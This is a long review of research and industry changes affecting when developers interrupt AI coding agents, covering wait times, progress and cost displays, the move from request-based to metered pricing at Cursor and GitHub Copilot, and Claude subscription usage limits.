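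Ordinary chatbot conversations provide some evidence of how often failures go unmentioned. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 look for failures in chat logs and judge whether each was visible in the conversation. It classed 79% as invisible, 12% as visible and 9% as mixed. The researchers attribute the frequency of one common type of failure to users abruptly abandoning the conversation. The 79% figure can't be applied to coding agents, because a failed test or a broken page makes errors harder to overlook in programming sessions than in chats. The model also decided what counted as a failure without confirmation from users.

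Watching developers at work avoids the problem, though only for small groups. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, observed 19 Microsoft developers who used the agent in the code editor Cursor to work on 33 open problems in software they knew. The participants thought aloud, and the researchers recorded their screens. The developers followed the agent live after 84% of their 269 prompts and stopped it early after 11%, more than twice the rate in the public logs. The researchers did not count the reasons for stopping. All but one of the participants worked by remote control on a researcher's computer, so they presumably weren't using up their own money or allowance. The sessions also date from early 2025, when agents were much weaker, and most participants had never used one before.

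One of the few developers who had used Cursor before noticed that a set of tests was taking unusually long and, knowing the project, concluded that they were failing. The developer did not stop the agent or tell it about the failure, and worked on the problem by hand until the agent reached the same conclusion. The delay had alerted the developer to an error, but a log of the session would show only an agent running tests without interruption.

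## Waiting minutes for an agent, and what time and progress displays change

The Cursor user who guessed that the tests were failing knew how the project normally behaved. Waiting was a small part of programming with AI at that time. In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers worked on real tasks and could use AI tools on a randomly chosen subset. They spent 4% of their time on those tasks waiting for output, and gave mixed reports on whether the waiting mattered.

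Agents now often work for minutes at a time. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call the resulting pauses "micro-waits" in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, interviewed 12 regular agent users at a large technology company, eleven of whom used agents several times a day. The participants were four software engineers, four designers and four researchers, and their tools included coding agents, research assistants and video generators. The interviewers asked each person to recount two or three recent waits in detail, because people describe specific events more reliably than their habits.

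### Staying or leaving

Ten of the 12 interviewees said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped the run. But most found the agent's trace (the running record of its reasoning and actions) hard to read, and watching it often felt like a waste of time. One interviewee without a technical background could not evaluate the agent's work at all and simply trusted it.

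Most of the same people also left at times. Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven turned to their phones or social media and tended to stay on them longer than they had intended. One said they missed the end of a run "all the time", even when watching for it.

The user who stopped the agent for opening the wrong folder was responding to an error, but noticing it took patience, since a user who had left to read email would have missed it. Pu and colleagues report no interviewee who stopped a run merely because it was slow. But their interviews concentrated on how people leave an agent and come back to it, so they are weak evidence that such stops are rare.

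### Why an unknown wait costs more than a long one

The interviewees complained mainly that they could not predict how long they would wait. One said an agent might finish in five seconds or in an hour.

Suppose a command takes ten minutes, and the user loses one minute of concentration on other work each time they check on the agent. A user who knows the duration checks once, at the end, and loses one minute. A user who doesn't know it might check every two minutes, losing five minutes of concentration and leaving the finished agent idle for one minute on average, a total of six minutes. Checking every five minutes takes two minutes of concentration and leaves the finished agent idle for about two and a half, a total of about four and a half minutes.

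A notification at the end removes most of this burden, and some tools for long research jobs already send one. But a process that hangs never triggers the notification, so a cautious user still has to check. Six participants in the team's later experiment described having to leave a side task to check on the agent.

The distribution of turn lengths makes the problem worse, because the expected remaining wait can grow as time passes. In the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, the median turn took 38 seconds and the mean was 4.3 minutes. The shorter half of the turns adds almost nothing to that mean, so the longer half must average about eight minutes. A user still waiting after 38 seconds therefore has more than seven minutes left on average, which is longer than the expected wait at the start. Each minute that passes makes it more likely that this is one of the long turns, whereas a download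 of known size gets a minute closer to finishing.

Users who leave a run also lose its context. Some interviewees wanted to ask questions about the work or plan the next step but expected a message to interrupt the agent, so they opened a second chat. That chat had no record of what the agent had done, and people sometimes started another agent run to collect the same information again.

### A side chat for the wait

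Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the main chat, to give people something useful to do without leaving. It can read the whole conversation, the reasoning trace and the code the agent is writing, but it cannot change the work. Users can ask it questions and prepare their next instructions there. Sidecar also suggests ideas to explore and lists choices the agent has made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs.

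Sixteen people from a large technology company tried Sidecar. Eight generated short promotional videos and eight built small web tools or games. Each did one task with Sidecar and one without it, in varying order, and spent around 15 minutes on each. The software recorded how long each wait lasted and whether the participant stayed on the agent's page. Participants then filled in a survey about both conditions.

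The waits were about equally long, with a median of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 seconds with it. Without Sidecar, people spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs and left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits. With it, they spent 13% of the time on other tabs and left during 7 of 63 waits. The survey used scales from 1 to 7:

| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | Significant after correction for 11 comparisons |
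|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away while waiting | 6.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | Yes |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | No |
| Frustration | 3.0 | 3.5 | No |

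Mental demand doubled. Participants welcomed some of the extra thinking because it concerned their task, but they also had to work out what suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work. Suggestions about more than the next step were especially tiring. Ratings for understanding barely changed, so a summary of the agent's decisions did not clearly solve the problem of the unreadable trace. With 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. Five participants said novelty contributed to their engagement, and none of them had a real stake in the result.

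The team did not count how often people stopped the agent, and the instructions made stops less likely because participants had to keep the agent running and its page open, though they could otherwise do whatever they normally did during a wait. Still, six of them used Sidecar to notice decisions they didn't want before the agent had finished. One saw that the agent was making a different kind of game from the one they wanted, and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood the agent's plan only when the finished interface appeared.

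According to the paper, another participant treated a deviation from the prompt as grounds to interrupt the agent. The participant said Sidecar "could" help end a task early and save tokens, so they may not have actually stopped a run. The remark does connect stopping over errors with stopping over cost, since the participant valued catching an error partly for the tokens it would save.

A panel like this could raise or lower the number of interruptions. Users who notice unwanted decisions sooner would interrupt more often, but those who can store a new idea in the panel would not need to interrupt just to pass it on. In Anthropic's data, users interrupted most often to supply missing context or corrections, so the reduction could be large.

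### What a display can show

In the experiment, Google's coding agent Antigravity showed a live reasoning trace and the work as it grew on screen, although it didn't display all the code in long files. The video generator in Google's AI Studio showed mainly a spinner and then the finished clip. Participants without Sidecar switched away considerably more during the video task.

An elapsed-time counter is the simplest addition, but it only helps users who know how long such work usually takes. Jellyfish Research's published turn lengths imply that a turn that has lasted eight minutes has about a one in five chance of passing 27 minutes, and a turn that has lasted 27 minutes has about a one in ten chance of passing 94. These odds are for all turns together, so a user who knows that the agent has just started a two-hour build would ignore them.

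In *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026), 425 people answered two sets of questions about pictures of geometric objects, with a wait of 10, 30 or 60 seconds in between. During the wait they saw a timer counting up, a timer counting down, or no timer. The wait felt longer without a timer than with a countdown (4.06 against 3.70 on a seven-point scale). But people who saw the countdown reported more frustration than those who saw the timer counting up (30.7 against 24.1 on a scale of 100). The timers made no significant difference to how well people did on the second set.

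The experiment shows that a timer can change how people experience a wait without changing the work that follows. It could not show whether a timer makes people give up, because the second set of questions loaded automatically and participants had nothing to cancel. Tan and Nov also excluded 165 people who had answered fewer than 80% of the questions, so the analysis would miss any of them who had lost patience during the wait. A countdown was possible only because the researchers had set the duration in advance.

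It is hard to build a progress bar for an agent, mainly because nobody knows how long the run will take. Agents backtrack and branch, unlike a program that copies a known number of files. Pu and colleagues had a language model predict the length of a wait from the prompt and the first signs of activity, but the predictions were not accurate enough. They were usually too long and varied a lot with the model and product, so the team used measured elapsed time instead. A designer could still draw a bar that moves smoothly, and earlier experiments reviewed by Tan and Nov found that changing a bar's speed or animation can make identical waits seem shorter. Users might then wait more calmly without learning anything about the run.

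A list of steps avoids the false precision of a percentage and shows the user the agent's plan, which may be wrong. But steps differ greatly in length, since a few slow commands take up most of the time agents spend on tools. A user who sees six of seven steps ticked off may still have most of the wait ahead if the seventh is the full test suite.

The reasoning trace contains the most information about errors, and something like it presumably revealed the wrong folder. But research that Pu and colleagues cite found that long traces can impair users' performance and leave them poor at judging how well they did. The trace also tends to stop while a command runs, because the model writes nothing until it receives the result, and this is when a user is most likely to wonder whether anything is happening.

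### Evidence from web pages, queues and chatbots

Research on waiting is much older than AI agents, and most of it concerns systems that differ from them in important ways. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) summarises three thresholds that interface designers have long used. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second preserves the user's train of thought, and attention drifts after about ten seconds. Tan and Nov add that people searching for information online tolerate about two seconds without feedback, and that many more give up after 10 to 15 seconds.

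Users interrupt only a small percentage of agent turns. If these figures applied directly to agents, users would abandon most turns, because the median turn lasts around 40 seconds. The difference is probably that an agent keeps working when its user opens another tab, whereas a person who closes a slow web page, hangs up on a call centre or walks out of an emergency department loses the service. The ten-second threshold may therefore be a fair guide to when users stop watching an agent, but it is a poor guide to when they interrupt it.

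Visible work can also make a wait more acceptable. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) summarises experiments that Buell and Norton published in 2011 on simulated travel and dating websites. People who watched a display of the search, such as a list of the airlines being checked, valued the service more than people who received identical results at once. Buell and Norton called this effect the labor illusion. The number of sites actually searched made no difference to participants. The display raised perceived value at every wait length between 10 and 60 seconds, but the value tended to fall as the wait grew.

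If the effect carries over to agents, a busy trace could make users more patient with both good and bad runs, because an agent that repeats a failing command also produces steady visible activity. Users might take this activity for effort and let a hopeless run continue. They might also stop a healthy run because the screen is blank. Nobody has tested this with agents, and people who read the trace closely might notice the repetition.

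Chen and colleagues found a related effect in chatbots, using records from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer, which appeared in a fraction of a second instead of gradually. The team compared 265 answers that had received decisive votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of those votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version incomplete or incorrect. Voters may have credited the effort they could see, or gradual text may just be easier to follow, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

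The researchers also studied the effect of delay separately from question difficulty, because busy servers slowed some answers for reasons that had little to do with the question. Across 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Nearly all of the drop occurred in the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to ask a follow-up than in the fastest tenth. Slower replies also made people less likely to continue in 4.4 million replies from ordinary ChatGPT use.

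This is the closest any of these studies comes to observing impatience in people's behaviour, and the effect is modest even when the wait is nearly two minutes. It concerns whether people ask again after receiving an answer, not whether they stop one in progress. The compar:IA records contain only completed answers, so they omit anyone who gave up halfway. A visitor may also have stopped asking because the answer was good enough.

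Laboratory experiments with AI assistants have mostly measured users' opinions. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin its answer. The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent. The two-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than the nine-second group (6.09) and the twenty-second group (6.11) did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it to mean that the assistant was thinking. Others suspected a technical fault, most often in the twenty-second group. The experiment did not test whether people would interrupt a slow answer, because the interface disabled the buttons for sending, editing, regenerating and starting a new chat while the chatbot was working.

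Delays that people take for thinking in a writing assistant can spoil a conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) compared animated characters that replied with different delays. Of 54 participants, 31 preferred the character that took 1.5 seconds and 33 disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. Longer delays also lowered trust and participants' reported willingness to continue, which is not a measure of how many actually left.

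Visible reasoning gives users a way to interpret the delay. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that show their thinking. Participants commonly took thinking time as a sign of effort, and some who used a chatbot designed to offer expertise described more trust in its suggestions. These findings come from participants' accounts of short conversations, and the effect on their patience with a twenty-minute coding job is unknown.

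### Slow is not the same as stuck

Long agent turns often consist of waiting for other software, whereas chatbot delays come mainly from the model. Jellyfish Research examined what agents were building in the longest 0.1% of turns and inferred from the saved code changes why those turns took so long. In user-interface work, agents waited for tests that operate the whole application as a user would and for automatic screenshot comparisons. In data work, they waited for large processing jobs and database changes. Work on logins and permissions had the lowest share of idle time. These inferences deserve only modest weight because they come from a vendor and rest on descriptions of finished code.

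The same data suggest that length alone is a poor reason to stop a turn. The longest 0.1% of turns produced an average of 0.404 commits, or saved sets of code changes, compared with 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. A rule that halted every turn after 94 minutes would have cut short the group that produced the most code per turn. At that average, at least about 60% of the long turns ended without a commit. Some may have failed, but others may have produced useful analysis or code that the user saved later.

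A long wait suggests that a command has hung only once some healthy runs would have finished. Suppose that a test suite takes between 8 and 12 minutes, with every duration in that range equally likely, and that one run in ten hangs forever. After six minutes of silence, the chance of a hang is still 10%, because no healthy run would have finished yet. By 11 minutes, three-quarters of healthy runs would have finished, so the chance has risen to 31%, and after 12 minutes it is 100%. A user who stops the run at six minutes because the screen is blank will be stopping a healthy run nine times out of ten. Knowing the normal range would let the user avoid this by waiting until 12 minutes have passed.

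The software could supply the normal range, which a counter cannot, by showing how long the same command took before. Output from the command itself would help even more. If the screen shows that 412 of 900 tests have finished, and a minute later 460, the user knows that the process is moving and needs about nine more minutes at that rate. The agent may still be running the wrong tests, and the user couldn't tell that from either number.

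## Running costs on screen and the change to metered prices

A screen that shows elapsed time or finished tests can also show what a run has cost so far. Whether that figure gives the user a reason to stop depends on how the user pays. In June 2025 the maker of the code editor Cursor changed how it charged for its agent, and many customers learned of the change from their bills.

### How Cursor stopped counting requests

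Until 16 June, a subscriber to Cursor's $20-a-month Pro plan could send 500 requests a month to models from outside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. On that date Cursor replaced the 500 requests with $20 of model use at API prices, the per-token rates that model companies charge software developers. Subscribers also had unlimited use of Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model.

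Truell (2025), in *Clarifying our pricing*, the company's account of the change, explained that newer models could use far more tokens on a single request, so the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. The typical customer lost little, because at median token use $20 covered about 225 requests to Sonnet 4, compared with 250 of any size under the old plan, and more than 500 requests to Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But a median Sonnet request now cost about 9 cents, and one that used ten times as many tokens cost about 89 cents, so the month's $20 would cover only 22 of them.

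Cursor's wording made the surprise worse. The company had announced "unlimited usage" without making clear that this applied only to Auto. It had also called the $20 pool "rate limits", which suggests a temporary slowdown rather than a sum of money that runs out. The programmer Willison noted in *Cursor* that the change confused a lot of people.

On 4 July Truell apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges since 16 June. Customers who had used up their $20 could switch to Auto or set a spend limit and pay for more use at cost. Cursor also changed its online dashboard to make it easier to see when a limit was near. Truell did not mention any figure that would update beside the agent while it worked. One annual subscriber complained in a forum post, *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing*, that the dashboard now tracked spending in dollars but still did not show whether the "local rate limit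 pool" would ever refill.

### What another minute costs

Cursor's old and new plans give a user different reasons to halt an agent. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged cost 11 cents and lasted 28 seconds per step on average, or about 24 cents a minute. The table compares what a user pays under each kind of price:

| Price | One more minute of agent work | Stopping saves | Starting again costs |
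|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Per request | Nothing | Nothing | Another request |
| Per token | About 24 cents | The cost of the remaining steps | The tokens needed to read the files again |

Many flat-fee subscriptions include a usage allowance. Users who have almost used it up have a reason to stop an agent, but the table doesn't include this reason.

When a tool charges per request, the user has paid for the whole run by the time it starts. Farajijobehdar, Köseoğlu Sarı and colleagues (2026) published in *Tokalator* their bill for a month of building their software with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that then charged by the request. They made 1,413 requests at a list price of 4 cents each, which came to $56.52 before discounts. Stopping a run would have saved them no money, and sending the task again would have cost another 4 cents.

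The price of an extra request discourages stopping only when the run might still succeed without help. If the agent has edited the wrong file, the user needs a second request to correct it whether they interrupt now or wait until the end. Four cents is also a small deterrent. Request pricing probably has more effect on what users ask for, since someone who pays the same for a one-line fix and an afternoon's work has a reason to put several jobs in one prompt, which makes runs longer.

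Request pricing also makes it worthwhile to wait when the agent is less likely to finish. In the example of the $40 task, the next ten minutes cost $3 in tokens and $5 in attention, so waiting was worthwhile only if the chance of finishing in that time exceeded 20%. If the tokens cost nothing extra, the threshold drops to 12.5%. If the user is busy with something else and waiting takes none of their attention, the threshold is 7.5% with metered tokens and zero without them. A user who pays by the request and isn't watching therefore never has a financial reason to stop the agent.

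Cursor's new plan combined two of these schemes. A subscriber who used $12 of the $20 pool paid nothing extra for any run that month, and Truell wrote that the vast majority of Pro users did not run out. For them, metering worked almost like a flat fee, unless they worried about running out. Only subscribers who had emptied the pool and chosen to buy more actually paid the 24 cents.

### Copilot makes the same change

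GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, began charging for Copilot by the token a year later. When it announced the change in April, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the user the same under the old scheme. At 24 cents a minute, two hours of uninterrupted agent work would use about $28 of tokens, for which a customer might have paid 4 cents, or a few times that with a more powerful model. GitHub had been covering much of the difference and no longer considered this sustainable.

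Since 1 June 2026, Copilot has charged in AI credits worth one cent each, according to the tokens used and the model's API price. Plan prices stayed the same. GitHub also removed the fallback that had let customers continue on a cheaper model after using up their requests. Customers have to set an additional budget to spend more than their included credits (GitHub, 2026). Companies can pool their employees' credits and set budgets for the whole firm, a department or one person.

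Later changes affected who pays and when, but not the price of running an agent for another minute. GitHub (2026) scheduled an upfront charge for every seat, starting 1 October, for business customers who pay by card or PayPal. Spending controls and the option to buy more credits remained.

GitHub handled the change more openly than Cursor had. It gave more than a month's notice, and its guide *Preparing for your move to usage-based billing* showed customers how to download a usage report and estimate their future bills.

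Comparing customers on the old and new prices could show whether prices affect how often people interrupt agents. Customers with annual plans could keep paying by the request until their plan ended, according to GitHub's *What changed with Copilot billing (legacy)*, while monthly subscribers had to switch to metered prices on 1 June. The two groups have therefore used the same product under different prices for several months. They differ in other ways, since annual subscribers had committed to Copilot for longer and could choose to switch. GitHub also raised the number of requests that each model uses up on the annual plans. A difference in how often the two groups stop agents would still be informative, but GitHub does not appear to have published this comparison.

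### What the screen shows and when

In the code editor Visual Studio Code (2026), Copilot users could already see the cost of each turn, and since 24 June they can also see the total for a session. Claude Code shows a session's cost when the user types a command. The usage page in a Copilot account covers a whole billing cycle and breaks spending down by model. According to GitHub, users generally can't trace the credits on that page to a particular prompt or session, so someone who finds a large total there can't tell which run they should have stopped.

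Some people who used Copilot through an employer could not see even a monthly total at first. Copilot showed their use only as a percentage of a personal budget, which many did not have. GitHub's *Copilot users can now see AI credits used per billing cycle* (2026) announced the fix on 20 July, seven weeks after the new prices took effect.

Any cost display lags behind actual spending, because the software learns how many tokens a response used only after it arrives. The figure updates at most once per model call and doesn't change while the agent waits for a command to finish. During a four-minute test suite, the elapsed time may make the user think something is wrong, while the unchanged cost figure shows that waiting is free. But if the suite runs long enough for the cached context to expire, the next model call costs far more than usual, and the user sees the increase only after the tests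 have finished.

Since July, users of Copilot's command-line version have also been able to set a credit limit for a single session, according to GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026). When an interactive session reaches its limit, Copilot prompts the user to raise or change it, then continues from where it stopped. If nobody is present, the run ends. A response already under way finishes first, so usage can exceed the limit.

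An agent that spends 11 cents a step would reach a limit of 300 credits ($3) after about 27 steps, or 13 minutes. The user then has to decide whether the task is worth more money, without having watched the cost rise. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 29% of respondents wanted a check-in like this when time or token use exceeded expectations.

### What users changed after the price did

When runs cost more, people can stop them early, choose a cheaper model, set smaller tasks or do without the agent. All of these lower the bill, but only stopping a run is an interruption, so a drop in spending doesn't show that users stopped more runs.

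In *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*, Jacobs collected reactions from Copilot users for the news site TechSpot. One had spent 171 credits on a single complex prompt, and another had used 5,000 credits, a quarter of the monthly allowance on the $100 plan, on a couple of code changes. A developer who made "very focused and deliberate changes" used 161 credits in a productive day. Others looked at cheaper models, with prices for a million output tokens ranging from about $1.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano to $30 for GPT-5.5. One user expected to leave Copilot after losing 21% of a month's credits in a day. None of the people quoted described stopping an agent partway through, but people who post complaints and tips online are more likely to mention unusual bills than routine decisions to do so.

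Uber limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each AI coding tool after it overspent its AI budget, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). At 24 cents a minute, $1,500 pays for more than 100 hours of agent work. A $3 run uses 0.2% of the cap, so most employees would have little reason to stop it, except near the end of a month of heavy use.

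The software vendor Larridin, which followed the case into August, summarized Uber's remarks to investors. According to that summary, Uber set cheaper default models for some tasks and helped employees understand their spending. The cost per token fell while use kept growing, and total spending stayed mostly stable. If this second-hand account is accurate, Uber controlled its bill largely by choosing cheaper models. The account doesn't show whether employees stopped more runs.

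Some firms had previously rewarded heavy AI use. Willison (2026) contrasted Uber's cap with "tokenmaxxing" leaderboards, on which employees competed to use the most AI. Another vendor, Hyrax, claimed in *When AI Coding Budgets Break* that Tesla ranked engineers by token use for six months and then capped their spending at $200 a week, though the post is weak evidence for what Tesla did. Letting a hopeless run continue helps an engineer's ranking on such a leaderboard but uses up their budget under a cap. A company with logs from before and after a cap could compare how often people stopped agents, but neither vendor describes such a comparison.

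The most direct evidence on cost displays comes from Farajijobehdar and colleagues, who built Tokalator, a Visual Studio Code extension that estimates how many tokens a developer's open files, instructions and conversation will use. They surveyed 50 software engineers who had used it for at least one working day. The most valued feature, named by 82%, was a preview of the next turn's token cost. Some participants learned that one turn could use more than 6,000 tokens and adjusted their prompts. One participant found that standing instructions used 4,800 tokens every turn, cut them by 60% and reported a noticeable drop in daily cost.

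The survey is weak evidence even for these changes. The participants selected themselves, the team that made the tool collected the answers, and there was no comparison group. The researchers treat the findings as a source of hypotheses, but they also argue that the main barrier to efficient use is a lack of real-time feedback, not developers' awareness or intent. A survey of people who had chosen to try a token counter can't establish that.

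The survey also did not measure stopping. A preview appears before the turn starts, when the user can still shorten the prompt or decide not to send it, but there is no run to interrupt. Tokalator also does not track an agent's spending closely. It assumes that each turn of conversation adds 800 tokens, but a single agent step in the logs of Zhu and colleagues added more than twice as many.

### Taxi meters, internet tariffs and electricity displays

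Research on other metered services is better, but it answers slightly different questions. Prelec and Loewenstein (1998), in *The Red and the Black*, proposed that paying causes a small pain, which spoils people's enjoyment of a service if they pay while using it. A taxi meter is the standard example, because the passenger watches the price rise throughout the ride. People who have paid in advance can enjoy the service almost as if it were free. The evidence came largely from questions about imagined purchases. For instance, most respondents preferred to pay for a holiday before taking it, but for a washing machine after it arrived.

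The theory suggests that showing a running cost would make agents less pleasant to use, but not that users would stop them. Taxi passengers who hate the meter usually stay in the car because they want to reach their destination. Similarly, a user who stops an agent halfway may have nothing useful to show for it. Developers may also be spending their employer's money, which is presumably less painful than spending their own.

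Lambrecht and Skiera (2006), in *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It*, found that many customers of a German internet provider chose a flat rate although paying by use would have cost them less. The researchers attributed this to customers wanting insurance against a high bill, disliking the feeling of a running meter, and overestimating how much they would use. Customers who overpaid on a flat rate were not significantly more likely to leave the provider, while those who overpaid on a pay-per-use tariff were much more likely to leave.

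The wish for insurance should be at least as strong with agents, whose costs are hard to predict. The finding that customers left also fits the Copilot user who planned to go elsewhere. But the internet customers had chosen their tariffs, while Cursor and GitHub changed prices for existing subscribers. The study also looked at which plan people buy, not whether they cut a session short.

Jessoe and Rapson (2014), in *Knowledge Is (Less) Power*, come closest to the experiment that agent users need. They randomly assigned 437 households in Connecticut to three groups. One group faced sharp, temporary electricity price rises, announced beforehand. Another faced the same rises and had a home display showing its electricity use and the price in real time. The third was a control group. During the rises, households without a display cut their use by 0 to 7% compared with the control group, and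 households with one cut it by 8 to 22%.

The display made people respond more strongly to a price. The experiment had no group with a display and ordinary prices, so it can't show how a developer on a flat fee would respond to seeing a cost figure. Households could also save without giving anything up entirely, for example by turning down the air conditioning. Someone watching an agent's bill has fewer ways to save, because the agent chooses the steps. Electricity use repeats from day to day, so a household can learn which appliance is expensive and use that knowledge the next day. An agent user would learn more slowly, because two attempts at the same task can differ so much in cost.

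No randomised test of a cost display on people using AI agents appears to have been published. Farajijobehdar and colleagues had begun a controlled experiment with 20 to 30 participants, each working with and without Tokalator, but had not finished it when they wrote their paper. An experiment of that size could detect large changes in productivity or spending, but probably not in how often people stop the agent. If 25 people each completed 20 turns with the display and 20 without, there would be 500 turns in each condition. At the rates estimated from Anthropic's data, users would stop the agent for being slow, hanging or excessive in only about 4 to 8 of the 500 turns without the display. Even if the display doubled that number, the difference could easily be due to chance.

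## Usage limits that end work before the task does

Subscribers who pay a flat fee have no growing bill to make them interrupt an agent, but their usage allowance can run out while it is working. This can happen with Claude Code, which Anthropic includes in its paid Claude subscriptions.

### Two limits at once

Most paid Claude plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. According to Anthropic's help pages, the five-hour period starts with the subscriber's first message, and the allowance fully resets five hours later. Someone who starts at 9:00 and has used everything by 11:30 must wait until 14:00. The weekly allowance resets at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to the account.

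Every request counts against both limits, so heavy use, such as running many agents in parallel, can use up the weekly allowance before the five-hour period ends. How much a request uses depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the effort setting. Ordinary Claude chats draw on the same allowance, so long chats in the morning can leave too little for programming in the afternoon.

The plans for individuals have differed as follows since 30 October 2026, according to CafeF's *Claude Max 20x đổi tên thành Ultra, bỏ giới hạn 5 giờ*, a report on a Vietnamese news site:

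| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly allowance compared with Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | Yes | 1 times |
| Max | $100 | Yes | 5 times |
| Ultra | $200 | Not for verified accounts | 10 times |

Max and Ultra also have a separate weekly limit for Fable models.

### How the limits changed

When Anthropic introduced its $200 plan in April 2025, the five-hour limit was the only usage limit. The company named the plan Max 20x because its five-hour allowance was 20 times that of Pro. On 28 August 2025 Anthropic added a weekly limit for all models and another for Claude Opus 4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025).

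Anthropic told subscribers that the weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of them, based on their usage at the time. It gave account sharing, resale of access and agents running around the clock as reasons in an email that a reader copied into the forum thread *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. One subscriber on the $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage", according to the part of the announcement that Willison (2025) quoted.

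The 5% estimate would hold only if people kept using Claude as they had in July. Anthropic expected the weekly limit to allow 40 to 80 hours of work with its Sonnet 4 model. By October some Pro subscribers reported only six to eight hours, according to pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, published on a personal website. These complaints don't show how common the problem was, and the number of tokens used in an hour of agent work can vary widely.

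Most later changes raised the limits, though one lowered them for part of the day. Anthropic doubled both limits for Pro and Max in the last week of December 2025. It later reduced the five-hour allowance between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. That change became public through an engineer's post, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. In May 2026 Anthropic ended this reduction for Pro and Max and doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on most paid plans, as it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

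Anthropic raised the weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% on 13 May 2026, in an offer it extended to 19 August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). Saini (2026) reports in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that a permanent increase of 25% followed on 14 September. If Anthropic calculated the 25% from the level before the promotion, a subscriber who had 100 units a week in April had 150 in June and 125 in late September, which would have felt like a cut to someone used to the promotion.

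On 30 October Anthropic renamed Max 20x to Ultra and removed its five-hour limit for verified accounts, but left the weekly allowance unchanged. Anthropic decides which accounts are verified, using factors such as account and payment history. A subscriber had sued in June, arguing that the weekly limit made "20x" worth only six to eight times Pro. The court had not ruled by the time of the change.

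On 10 November Anthropic offered paying subscribers a free usage reset, because faults had made the service deduct too much usage from some accounts. According to Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026), subscribers had until 10 December to redeem it, and those who also qualified for a separate offer could hold up to four resets.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction with Codex. At the end of October, its three Pro plans, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, had no five-hour limit in Codex, according to CafeF. At about the same time, OpenAI doubled the allowances on these plans and on its Business Premium plan, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期*, 2026). A single long job on either company's $200 plan is therefore less likely to be cut off by a five-hour limit than it was a year earlier.

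### What happens to the run

Claude Code can warn users before they reach a limit, for example when they have used 85% of the five-hour allowance. Once they reach the limit, Claude Code blocks further requests until it resets, according to Anthropic's guide to error messages. An agent needs a new request for every step, so the run stops even if only one step remains.

Work done before the limit usually survives. Claude Code continuously saves the conversation to files on the user's computer, according to Anthropic, and edited files stay as the agent left them. It also saves the state of the code before each prompt as a "checkpoint", so users can go back to an earlier version after resuming. But if the agent was renaming a function in 30 files and stopped at the twelfth, the project may not work until someone finishes the job or restores the old version.

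Subscribers can leave a session open and let Claude Code continue the task shortly after the limit resets. The desktop app has offered this since August, but only for the five-hour limit (Anthropic, 2026), so the user has to return and restart a run that hits the weekly limit there. Usage limits also stop subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a job, before they finish. The main agent may receive the text a subagent had already written, but a subagent that had only used tools returns an error.

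Resuming after a long wait also uses up some of the new allowance, because the cached copy of the context has expired.

Subscribers who don't want to wait can buy usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, requests beyond the allowance then continue at standard API prices until the user reaches a monthly spending limit or the balance runs out. Partway through a run, a customer on a flat fee starts paying for each additional request.

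### Forced stops, early stops and extra use

A forced stop occurs when the allowance runs out and the provider blocks the next request. The 39% of survey respondents who often hit a limit before completing a task were describing forced stops, not interruptions by the user.

When a user stops a run early to save the remaining allowance for something else, the stop counts as an interruption because the user chose it.

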